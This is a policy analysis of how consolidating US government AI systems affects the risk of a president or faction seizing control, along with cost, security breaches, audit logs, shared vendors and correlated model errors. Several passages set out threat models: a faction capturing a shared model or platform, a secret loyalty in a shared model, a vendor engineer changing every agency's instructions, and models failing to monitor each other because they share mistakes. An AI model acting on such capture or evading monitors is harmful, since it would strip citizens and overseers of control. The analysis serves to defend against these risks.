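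DiNapoli notes that most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment still restricts surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act may require the White House to keep the model's inputs and outputs. Congress could make funding conditional on full logs. The president must also perform some duties personally, such as deciding whether to sign a bill. These limits would help investigators reconstruct what a president did, but few would stop a president from using the model to manage agencies more tightly.

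DiNapoli's claim of inevitability is less well supported. It relies partly on evidence that company executives increasingly use AI, including a survey in which 44 percent said they would override a planned decision because of AI's advice. The survey came from SAP, which sells business software, and what executives say they would do is weak evidence of how a president would behave.

### Obedient AI and AI that follows the law

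*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds two legal reasons why civil servants, unlike AI, might refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them if they refuse, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they obey. AI would also be less likely to expose abuses. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government came forward, but agencies will build AI to keep their secrets. AI may also act too quickly for a court to intervene, or act online without revealing that it works for the government.

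The three lawyers concede that the most advanced AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, and none of them opposes its use there. Their article is mostly a list of research questions. They ask whether engineers can build government AI that automatically complies with court orders or that can alert Congress to abuses. They also ask when delays caused by human decision-making are essential to liberty, and how far Congress can dictate a system's behavior through conditions on procurement.

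The most direct remedy is law-following AI, which would refuse unlawful actions as chatbots already refuse some dangerous requests. If it worked, every agency that used it would regain some of the resistance that human officials now provide. Rozenshtein doubts that anyone yet knows how to train a model to understand what following the law means. Congress would also have to require such training, probably over a president's veto.

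It is also hard to decide whose interpretation of the law the AI should follow. Suppose the attorney general issues an opinion that agencies may search citizens' tax records for political donations. The 2025 order makes that opinion binding on every employee, so a model built to follow the executive branch's official view of the law would run the search. A model that relied on its own legal judgment might refuse, but it might also refuse lawful orders, and its developer would then have a say in what the government could do. Court orders are a better starting point because an injunction names the parties and the conduct it forbids, so engineers could more easily build a system that stops when it receives one. But the system could still run the search until a court acted, and a president could try to replace it with one that lacked this feature.

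### Limits that remain on a sitting president

A president's authority covers only lawful orders, and officials without job protection have refused unlawful ones. When Richard Nixon's White House wanted tax audits of people on its enemies list, the leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes that Nixon could have dismissed both. They refused because they believed they had their own duty to execute the law, and because the IRS had a strong tradition of independence. Since these officials had no job protection to lose, the case suggests that officials may still resist after *Slaughter*. But their refusal mattered because the White House needed their help. A president who can have a model select the audits needs fewer people to cooperate, and can look for agency heads who are willing to.

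Courts bind presidents too, though sometimes late. In the humanities case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also found that DOGE officials had taken decisive control of the grants without any statutory authority. Congress had given the power to award grants to the endowment's chair, who must normally hear from an advisory council first. Using ChatGPT did not excuse the government, because the court considered it the government's "chosen instrument", according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. But the ruling came 13 months after the cancellations, and some scholars said they had already given up a year's teaching or another job to take up their grants.

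Trump announced the removal of Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor in *Trump v. Cook*, on 25 August 2025. Fifteen days later, a district court ordered that she could stay while her case continued. The Supreme Court blocked the order that would have kept Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC commissioner, in office, and ruled against her 15 months after her dismissal.

These dates suggest how much incompatible systems might help. Suppose an unlawful instruction would take three days to carry out through a shared tool, but two months if engineers first had to connect several agencies' databases. A court that acted within 15 days, as Cook's did, would stop it in time only if the systems were separate. A court that took 13 months would be too late in both cases. Separate systems therefore help when someone outside the government learns of an order quickly and a judge is willing to halt it before deciding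 the whole case. Outsiders are less likely to learn of an order quickly if it is carried out by AI that never leaks.

Congress has slower tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that it can take powers back from agencies or break them up, and that it can require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Where the president's party has only a narrow majority on a commission, a supermajority rule would require at least one member from outside that party to agree. Gorsuch warns that a president would probably veto a law that reduced the agencies' power. A condition attached to a spending bill may be more likely to survive, because a president who vetoes the bill also loses the money.

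### A president in office and a faction without authority

Without a president's authority, a general, a company executive or a hacker faces a different obstacle at each of the five layers of control.

| Layer of control | President in office | Faction without legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Gives orders to agency heads and dismisses those who refuse | Must deceive, persuade or coerce them |
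| Contracts and money | Directs purchasing within the limits set by Congress | Must own a supplier or corrupt several buyers |
| Platform | Instructs administrators through their superiors | Must recruit administrators or break into each system |
| Model | Sets terms for vendors or uses an open model | Must tamper with several developers' models |
| Data | Orders agencies to share records where statutes allow | Must steal the records or gain access to each store |

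Dispersion multiplies the work in the right-hand column. In the middle column, it mostly adds delay, except in the states or where a statute or court gives a federal official grounds to refuse.

However, a faction can sometimes use the president's authority for itself. The two DOGE employees named in the humanities case held no office that entitled them to cancel grants, yet the endowment gave way to them. A small team that maintained a presidential screening model would be even better placed, because it could replace the president's preferences with its own on thousands of minor questions and agencies could not easily tell. A faction would then need to capture only the system built to strengthen the president's control, instead of several hundred separate ones.

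The distinction can also break down over time. A president who tried to stay in office after losing an election would lose legal authority on a known date, and every agency head and system administrator would have to decide whether to keep obeying. Separate systems would matter more then than during an ordinary presidential term, because different people would make that decision for each one. If agencies had already handed the work to AI that accepted any instruction from the White House, fewer people would have that decision to make.

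### How to tell whether friction still matters

Researchers could test Rozenshtein's argument. If AI is removing the practical limit on presidents, agencies that adopt more AI should change their decisions sooner after a White House directive. Agencies with separate systems should comply almost as quickly as those on a shared platform. The strongest evidence that friction still matters would come from an order that went to many agencies at once and that a court later held unlawful. Investigators could count how many agencies had carried it out by the date of the injunction, and compare those on shared systems with those on separate ones.

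Records of officials' disagreements with a screening model would also help. If officials often overrule the model and keep their jobs, it is advisory. If they almost never overrule it, the model may usually be right or they may be afraid to, and interviews with former staff could help show which.

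## The case for consolidation on cost, security and oversight

Separate systems may slow down unlawful orders, but they also slow down lawful ones and create extra expense and work every day, whether or not anyone is plotting to seize power. Supporters of consolidation think the protection isn't worth this. If 20 agencies each buy the same chatbot, they negotiate 20 contracts, vet its security 20 times and leave investigators with 20 sets of records. Supporters would rather do each of these jobs once, and do it well. They also point out that hackers and careless officials do harm every year, while a coup is only a possibility.

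### What OneGov has saved

GSA makes the cost argument through OneGov, a program it launched in April 2025 to negotiate technology prices as if the government were one customer. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's buying arm, said at a webinar that agencies that buy separately duplicate work, end up with different terms and lose bargaining power (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). When it announced its latest agreement with OpenAI, GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI deals. GSA says those deals expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

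GSA calculates "estimated cost avoidance" by subtracting the price an agency paid from the vendor's commercial list price and multiplying the difference by the quantity bought, a GSA spokesperson told Washington Technology (*GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov*, 2026). Where GSA lacks transaction data, it adds savings that vendors report. The total does not measure money left over in a budget.

Recorded savings can be much larger than actual savings. Suppose a vendor lists a chatbot license at $300 a year and sells an agency 20,000 licenses for a dollar in total. GSA would record a saving of almost $6 million. But if the agency would otherwise have bought only 2,000 licenses at the list price, it has saved about $600,000. If it would have bought none, it has saved nothing, although its staff have gained a useful tool. The $1.4 billion works out at $400 for each employee with access, and many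 agencies would probably not have paid that much. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the deals as a way for agencies with "early, light contact" with AI to experiment with low-risk uses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says*.

The nearest audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covers another GSA program, the Technology Modernization Fund. GAO counted savings separately from cost avoidance and found that the fund's projects had saved about $13.5 million by June 2025, after spending of $1.03 billion, though it expected eventual savings of about $1.06 billion. According to Nextgov/FCW's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026), GSA's head objected that the distinction understated the fund's benefits. OneGov's savings total would probably be much smaller if counted the same way, since GSA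 officials said in MeriTalk's *GSA Says OneGov Is Saving Hundreds of Millions* that the savings came largely through cost avoidance.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* includes an audit of whether GSA calculates OneGov savings accurately. But the office's *Audit Reports* page lists no such audit among those issued from March to mid-August 2026, or among its later entries, which reach 10 November.

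That audit would be useful because GSA's calculation relies on sales data that contractors report. More than 72 percent of such data from its main catalogue was unusable in August 2025, according to *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) by the agency's inspector general. The total could also be too low. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, notes in Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026) that some agencies may have used OneGov prices to negotiate discounts on their own contracts, which GSA does not see.

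### What the discounts may cost later

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the cheapest deals will weaken the government's bargaining position. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop. The main reason is habit, because switching products would disrupt months of work. Federal procurement rules include a warning about vendors who enter a market below cost.

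The price of ChatGPT has already moved in that direction. Agencies that used to pay a token sum for access now pay for metered use at half price. But the new agreement has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency whose staff are still used to a second model can leave. Tillipman's warning therefore applies most to agencies that use one product for everything they do.

A central buyer can also pass a bad price on to the agencies that rely on it. Agencies that order from GSA's main catalogue do not have to judge whether a price is fair, because GSA has already done so. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) describes an audit of frequently bought products that found the highest and lowest prices for the same item sometimes differed by more than 1,000 percent. The auditors recommended telling agencies to check prices themselves.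 GSA's buying arm rejected that recommendation but accepted several others.

GSA may also lack the staff to buy for everyone. A March 2025 executive order put it in charge of ten categories of common purchases worth $488.9 billion a year. GSA's inspector general estimated that consolidation on this scale would require 20 times its current buying operations, and the agency had just lost more than 300 contracting staff. It hopes to make up the difference partly with automation and AI. But the inspector general found that an earlier GSA automation program's claim to have freed more than 240,000 working hours a year was inaccurate and unreliable.

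Bulk buying can still be worthwhile. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the largest federal health programs, has negotiated discounts beyond OneGov's, but a small agency lacks that bargaining power and probably does better with GSA's price. Avoiding duplicate work offers a smaller saving. GAO has urged OMB and GSA to stop agencies from duplicating shared services, which could save tens of millions of dollars over three years, according to FedScoop.

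### One security review for many agencies

FedRAMP, an older federal program, vets cloud services centrally so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the security tests. A cloud provider documents how its service meets a standard set of security controls, and an independent assessor tests them. Federal officials review the evidence and authorise the service. Other agencies can then use the same evidence to decide whether to grant their own authority to operate. A 2022 law requires them to presume that the existing assessment is adequate.

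Nobody has a reliable figure for what duplicate reviews cost the whole government. In a January 2024 report on FedRAMP, GAO collected estimates from agencies and providers that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions per authorisation, and found that agencies did not track the costs consistently. In a hypothetical case where a full review costs $200,000 and reading an existing file costs $20,000, 20 agencies that each do a full review spend $4 million. If one does the review and 19 reuse it, they spend $580,000 in total. Reuse also lets agencies start using the service months earlier.

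But when 20 agencies rely on one review, 19 of them inherit whatever the first reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. A second independent reviewer would reduce the chance that both miss it to 9 percent, and a third would reduce the chance that all three miss it to 2.7 percent. The last dozen of 20 reviewers would add almost nothing. For an important service, two or three full reviews would capture most of the benefit of 20 at a fraction of the cost, as long as the reviewers do not all use the same checklist and overlook the same things.

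### One strong defense and one large target

Small agencies struggle to hire good security staff to patch and monitor their systems. Supporters of consolidation would have one capable team protect all those systems, which would leave attackers with fewer weak points. The objection is that an attacker who gets past that team can compromise every system at once.

Both sides can cite the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which the government disclosed in 2015. OPM handled more than 90 percent of the government's background investigations, so it held the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and treatment for mental illness. Hackers whom American officials linked to China took background records on 21.5 million people and personnel files on 4.2 million, many of whom were in both groups. They also took 5.6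 million people's fingerprints.

In 2016, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee concluded that OPM's leaders had failed to act on years of warnings from their inspector general, and that basic precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, could have prevented the theft or limited the damage. Supporters of consolidation can fairly blame OPM's poor defenses and argue that a better team would have kept the hackers out, but equally poor defenses at an agency that held only its own employees' forms would have exposed far fewer people. The CIA kept its own clearance files elsewhere but still withdrew officers from Beijing as a precaution, the Washington Post reported, because China could check the embassy's staff against the stolen records and notice who was missing.

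The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online, a cloud email service, is harder for supporters of consolidation to explain, because Microsoft is among the best-funded defenders in the world. Hackers linked to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. They used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has signed in, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let those tokens open organisations' accounts too. The hackers read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

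The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still could not say how the hackers had obtained the key. Exchange Online had passed FedRAMP review, and the board recommended that the program periodically re-examine older authorisations. A shared service can therefore pass a common security review and still fail for many customers at once.

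Whether a single system is safer depends partly on which loss the government most wants to avoid. If 20 agencies with separate systems each had a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the government could expect to lose 10 percent of its records each year, and there would be an 88 percent chance of at least one breach. If merging them into one better-defended system cut the chance of a breach to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to 2 percent of records a year, but the chance of losing at least half the records in one year would rise from less than one in 100,000 to one in 50.

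Someone responsible for ordinary security would reasonably choose the merged system, but someone worried about a faction taking control of the state's AI would care more about the rare event in which all of it is compromised at once. The chance of that is tiny under separate systems only if their failures are unrelated, which they won't be when the agencies rent the same model or cloud.

A merged system is better at keeping out thieves, but spending more on conventional security does little to stop a faction plotting a coup if its members already run the system or can give orders to the people who do. The OPM thieves could copy records but had no authority over the agencies that had supplied them, while the administrator of a shared AI service might be able to change what it does for every agency.

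GSA's recent record suggests that central bodies are not always better at security. Its technology office lost 40 percent of its staff in the 2025 cuts. Its inspector general later found sensitive documents and correspondence in Google Groups that every GSA user could open. In October 2026 the inspector general reported, according to the report's title, that other restricted files had been improperly exposed in the agency's Google Drive. Other agencies make ordinary mistakes like these too, but in a body that serves the whole government they could affect many more people.

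### One log or hundreds

An investigator checking whether officials used AI to search for the president's critics would find one complete log easier to examine than hundreds of partial ones, because agencies record different events, keep them for different periods and describe them in different ways. With a unified log, one technical team could search for the same suspicious pattern across all agencies, and a court or congressional committee would know where to send its demand for records. Clear responsibility also makes it harder for officials to blame someone else.

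*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It compares six AI systems from six countries over ten stages of each system's life, from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to its current state. The six are license plate readers in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in the United Kingdom, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender system for identifying targets in Gaza, a policing platform in China's Xinjiang region, and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces. The paper examines each one for features that made coercion easier or accountability weaker.

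Sania and colleagues found that both centralized and fragmented systems could escape control. Centralized systems run by the executive, especially in security and military bodies, often faced no formal checks, because fewer institutions had the power to veto or constrain them. Russia's law on biometric data, for instance, exempts police and intelligence work. According to reports the paper cites, by 2022 police had used Sfera to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. In fragmented systems, so many parties shared responsibility that none clearly had it. With the American plate readers, for example, the vendor could not detect abuse by users, and no single body could shut the network down.

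This finding weakens the simple case for either fragmentation or consolidation. Adding more owners does not by itself ensure that any of them checks the others, and a single log does not help investigators who have no right to see it. The log could also be misused because, like DiNapoli's presidential model, it could show the White House which officials were resisting.

Amsterdam's fraud detector, which city officials developed in-house, is the only one of the six that a government is known to have formally dismantled. The city and outside evaluators tested it together. The developers found that it wrongly flagged some groups more often, and officials had data showing that it performed worse than the existing process. The case somewhat supports clear ownership and shared records, since the city knew who was responsible and what the tests had found. But a city owned the detector, and nothing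 in the case required a national system.

The comparison has considerable limits. Sania and colleagues relied on public English-language sources, mostly examined in July and August 2025, which contained little about how most of the systems were designed or tested. They did not study features that counteract abuse, so they cannot say whether a good log or an independent auditor would have helped. They chose systems used for surveillance, policing and similar purposes, which leaves out routine, well-run government software. Their measure of centralization includes how much influence the executive has over a system, so it is not surprising that the most centralized systems answered mainly to the executive. The claim about fragmentation rests largely on one American company's network.

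State Department analysts discovered the Exchange Online intrusion in June 2023 because their department had paid Microsoft for unusually detailed logs and had written its own alert for odd access to mailboxes. Customers without those logs could not have spotted the same activity. Microsoft, which ran the service for everyone, learned of the intrusion from the department. Consolidation would have helped by giving every agency the better logs, but a separate team with its own reasons to look was the one that noticed the intrusion.

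Moving purchases to GSA also shifts more of the scrutiny to GSA's inspector general, whose office had 234 employees in March 2026. GSA oversees more than $126 billion in products and services. Other inspectors general can still examine how their own agencies use what GSA buys, but a government that also merged the systems and their logs would depend heavily on a few overseers. Those overseers can be easy to remove. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, less than a year after the board published its findings about Microsoft.

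### Sharing purchasing while keeping control separate

Much of the case for consolidation concerns prices, standards and evidence, which agencies can share without letting anyone else run their AI. OneGov's agreement with OpenAI partly works this way. It sets one discount for federal, state, local and tribal governments, but each buyer places its own order, directly or through a reseller or cloud marketplace. FedRAMP similarly lets agencies share a security review while each grants and withdraws its own permission to operate.

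The same division is possible at each of the five layers of control:

| Layer of control | What agencies can share | What each agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Minimum safeguards | The decision to pause or stop a system |
| Contracts and money | Negotiated prices and terms | Its own orders, budget and right to cancel |
| Platform | Tested designs and security reviews | Its own administrators, accounts and encryption keys |
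| Model | Test results and reports of faults | The choice of model and its standing instructions |
| Data | Common formats for records and logs | The records and permission to read them |

Who holds the encryption keys and who administers the chatbots matter most. If one company hosts 20 agencies' chatbots but each agency holds the key to its own stored records, an intruder who copies the company's disks cannot read the records. The protection is weaker while a chatbot is in use, because the service must decrypt a document to summarise it. Giving each agency its own administrator would also prevent one official from changing every agency's standing instructions at once, as long as the company's engineers had no general override.

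Contracts can also divide the work between companies. In a cloud deal for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, Amazon Web Services took responsibility for the platform's price and delivery, while General Dynamics Information Technology stayed on to integrate it with the agency's systems, according to MeriTalk. GSA wanted to reassure traditional contractors that they still had a role, not to disperse power. Still, an integrator that knows the agency's systems makes it easier to change platforms later, and Tillipman wants agencies to build that ability to walk away.

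Logs could follow a common format and still have several custodians. Each agency would keep its own log and send copies to its inspector general and to a body that answers to Congress, such as GAO. To make tampering visible, the software could stamp each entry with a code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who deleted or altered an entry would break the chain of codes, and an outside custodian who held the latest code could prove the tampering. Because the format is shared, investigators could search many agencies' logs with the same tools, but they would need a legal basis for each search. The logs would contain sensitive material, so each additional custodian would give hackers another place to steal them from.

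These arrangements cost more than full consolidation. Twenty agencies would still need 20 sets of administrators, and the smallest might have to borrow staff from a larger one, which would bring back some of the shared control. Nobody has published an estimate of the extra cost for government AI. Judging by OneGov's figures, the extra cost need not cancel out the main saving, because GSA attributes that saving to discounts from list prices, and vendors gave those discounts to agencies that ordered separately.

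A president could still order all 20 administrators to adopt the same instructions, but the order would leave a record in 20 places. An engineer at a vendor that supplied all 20 agencies might be able to change the instructions without asking any of the administrators.

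## How separate government AI systems are when they share vendors, models and clouds

How many agencies one such engineer could reach depends on what the agencies have bought, and the government publishes only part of that information. The main public record is OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, which combines the lists that agencies must publish under a 2020 executive order and a later act of Congress. It has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Most of the rest were still in preparation, and agencies had retired about 9 percent of the total.

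Each entry describes one use of AI, such as summarising clinical records. The entries don't match systems or contracts one to one, because some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices.

### What the inventory counts and leaves out

Five agencies account for just over half of the entries. Health and Human Services reported 447, NASA 425, Veterans Affairs 367, Energy 340 and Justice 314. NASA had listed only 18 a year earlier, and its spokeswoman attributed the increase to newly reported research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count therefore partly reflects how thoroughly agencies report.

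High-impact uses are more concentrated. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 384 of the 445, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

The inventory excludes the Defense Department, which has the most force and by far the largest AI contracts. It also excludes the intelligence agencies, other agencies' national security uses and, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out, AI that DOGE deployed. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The Defense Department's contracts had a potential value of $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the total. Potential value is a ceiling that the department may never reach, and a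 keyword search misses AI sold under other names.

The data on shared suppliers has another gap. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common commercial products in a separate, consolidated list, because itemising every use would be impracticable. Agencies are most likely to have these products in common. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

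### What federal, state and city systems do

A faction that captured one agency's AI would gain less from capturing another's if the two did quite different jobs. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases, ten each at the federal, state and city levels. Dedyaev classed a case as "control" if the AI mainly helped officials monitor people, detect violations or restrict access to benefits, and as "support" if it mainly helped them deliver services. Five of the federal cases were control, four were support and one was mixed. Four of the state cases were control and six were support. Eight of the city cases were support, including chatbots for residents and tools that speed up building permits.

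The pattern is plausible, since the federal government runs the borders and the tax system, but the evidence is thin. Dedyaev counts a Postal Service system that sorts mail as control, and reclassifying it as support would leave the federal cases with more support than control. Two of the ten state cases, in Colorado and Texas, are laws that regulate AI rather than AI systems. Dedyaev also chose the cases to identify patterns and did not try to make them representative.

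The three levels of government are more alike in where they get their AI. None of the cities developed complex AI entirely on its own, and even high-security federal agencies relied heavily on commercial clouds. A city's permit tool and a federal border system have different purposes and data, and different people control them, but they may run on the same company's servers.

### The same suppliers under different agency names

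Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the inventory's entries and Claude in 25. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the Departments of Commerce, Energy, State, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were all using Anthropic's models before Trump ordered agencies to drop the company, so one order affected all five.

Looking only at contracts can miss such overlaps. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces what agencies wrote about the suppliers of their high-impact systems. NEC, a Japanese electronics company, appears in at least nine entries from four parts of Homeland Security: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service. Many of these entries are for checking travelers' identities. ICE has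 no contract with NEC for this technology and gets it through CBP. Similarly, the federal firearms bureau accesses Palantir's software through a state law enforcement system.

Palantir is an integrator, a company that joins an agency's databases and software into one working system. Fortune (2025) reports that ICE has used Palantir since at least 2011 and that the agency that handles visas and citizenship signed its own contract in late 2025. SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed in February 2026 on terms that let its agencies buy Palantir's products without a separate competition each time. The contract record from DHS (2026) shows a ceiling of $1 billion but no money committed at signing.

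Palantir has a $300 million agreement with the Agriculture Department, which uses its software to bring farmers' records together, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The Intercept (2026) reports that Palantir also works for the Internal Revenue Service. The Pentagon is another customer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that Palantir won 40 percent of the unclassified money the Pentagon spent through one fast-track buying method in fiscal 2025, though that was only $27 million. *Palantir Government Procurement Contracts*, a page from the reseller Carahsoft, lists contracts through which agencies in California and Pennsylvania can buy Palantir's products, but it doesn't show whether any have.

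These customers may each have their own installation, with their own data and administrators. Sharing Palantir as a vendor therefore does not put their records in one database, but a flaw or a disloyal engineer at the company could affect many of them.

One product can also depend on several suppliers. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude through its Palantir contract during the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military can choose among four cloud hosts, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, under a contract worth up to $9 billion that replaced a failed plan to use a single host. If those four host all the work under the contract, at least one must host a quarter or more of it, well above the tenth in Davidson's coup example. But being able to switch a system off doesn't necessarily let a cloud company direct it.

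Government AI systems and their vendors also vary. Denford and colleagues found that 87 percent of federal AI contractors held only one or two contracts. The high-impact systems include a heart-risk calculator from the American College of Cardiology and a financial stress test from Moody's, which have little in common with each other or with a chatbot. The overlap is greatest in general-purpose models, face matching, clouds and data integration. A faction would want most of these but would have little use for the heart-risk calculator.

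### One fault that reaches all five systems

In the earlier example, a faction had a 30 percent chance of capturing each of five systems, and a 0.24 percent chance of capturing all five if each attempt was independent. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the faction can exploit one fault that reaches all of them, such as a stolen key at a shared cloud host or a secret loyalty in a shared model. It can now succeed through that fault or, in the other 90 percent of cases, by capturing the five systems separately:

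0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.102, or about 10 percent

This is common-cause failure, and it does the most damage where dispersion seemed to offer the most protection:

| Systems the plot needs | Chance with no shared fault | Chance with a 10% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.24% | 10% |
| Any four | 3.1% | 13% |
| Any three | 16% | 25% |
| Any two | 47% | 52% |
| Any one | 83% | 85% |

Adding more systems barely helps when they can all share a fault. With ten systems and no shared fault, the chance of capturing them all would be about 0.0006 percent, but the possibility of a fault that reached all ten would keep it at 10 percent. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce that risk far more than doubling the number of systems.

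Dispersion still helps in this example if a plot needs all five systems. A single merged system exposed to the same fault would have a 37 percent chance of capture, nearly four times the chance that all five separate systems are captured. But if a plot needs only one system, having five is still much riskier than having one. Shared suppliers therefore remove much of the benefit of dispersion but leave its main drawback.

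The 10 percent figure is invented, and many shared faults would not help a faction. A cloud failure that shuts down five agencies' chatbots, for example, gives nobody control of them. A fault helps a faction only if it lets the faction direct the systems, or at least keeps the government's defenders from using them.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying from several developers protects less against ordinary mistakes than against a secret loyalty. Organisations that share a model, or use models with common ingredients such as training data, tend to fail on the same cases, a tendency researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

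In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points after accounting for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more, even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. An agency that bought the second model to check the first would have learned almost nothing.

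When models graded one another, they overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. This weakens the case for using one supplier's model to monitor another's, at least for mistakes that both tend to make.

Forecasting gives similar results. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this divides the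 number of forecasters, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation, and it makes Spiro's three models equivalent to about 1.2. Those models are now old, and some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much measured agreement between models can depend on whether the analysis allows for question difficulty. They reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for how hard each question was, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. This would suggest that the models agreed largely because they all got the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. But if all the models in a sample are alike, a weakness they share can look like a hard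 question under this method. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

If a forged order fools five agencies' models, the faction benefits whether the forgery was hard to spot or the models shared a weakness. The cause still affects the remedy, because better models would help in the first case and more varied models in the second.

Theory suggests that making models less likely to fail together can require more data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail at once. If five models each have their own dataset and each fails 30% of the time, the chance that all five fail together is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they share a dataset, retraining with different random choices can help when those choices caused the errors, but not when the data lack something that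 every model needs.

If 1 percent of claimants have an unusual but honest pattern of income, and five agencies train fraud detectors on the same 100 records, there is a 37 percent chance that the records include nobody from this group. All five detectors may then wrongly flag its members. If each agency draws its own 100 records, the chance that all five samples miss the group falls to 0.7 percent. One shared sample of 500 would be just as unlikely to miss the group, so the improvement comes from having more data. Real datasets are much larger, and the proof covers only simple yes-or-no classifiers, but agencies that buy five models trained on much the same internet text may face a similar problem.

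### What independence would require

Two AI systems are independent only if they have different makers, weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behavior), hosts and administrators. Having different makers is not enough, because two companies can sell products built on the same weights, and two different models can run on one cloud that the same engineers control.

The face-matching tools at CBP and ICE are not independent, because they share a maker and ICE depends on CBP for access. The Social Security Administration's policy assistant and the Copilot at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory have separate owners but share a listed supplier, Microsoft. New York's tool for detecting unemployment fraud and Los Angeles County's model for preventing homelessness, which the county developed with university researchers, probably have different makers, weights and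 administrators, though they could share a cloud. Independence seems fairly common among specialised tools like these but rare among general-purpose models, for which GSA's price list has five suppliers.

Nobody outside the government can quantify that impression, because agencies left the supplier's name blank for 330 of the 445 high-impact systems. ICE entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" instead of a name for four facial recognition uses, and the FBI wrote "AI Service Provider" for its license plate readers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the FBI described the output of another tool only as "text".

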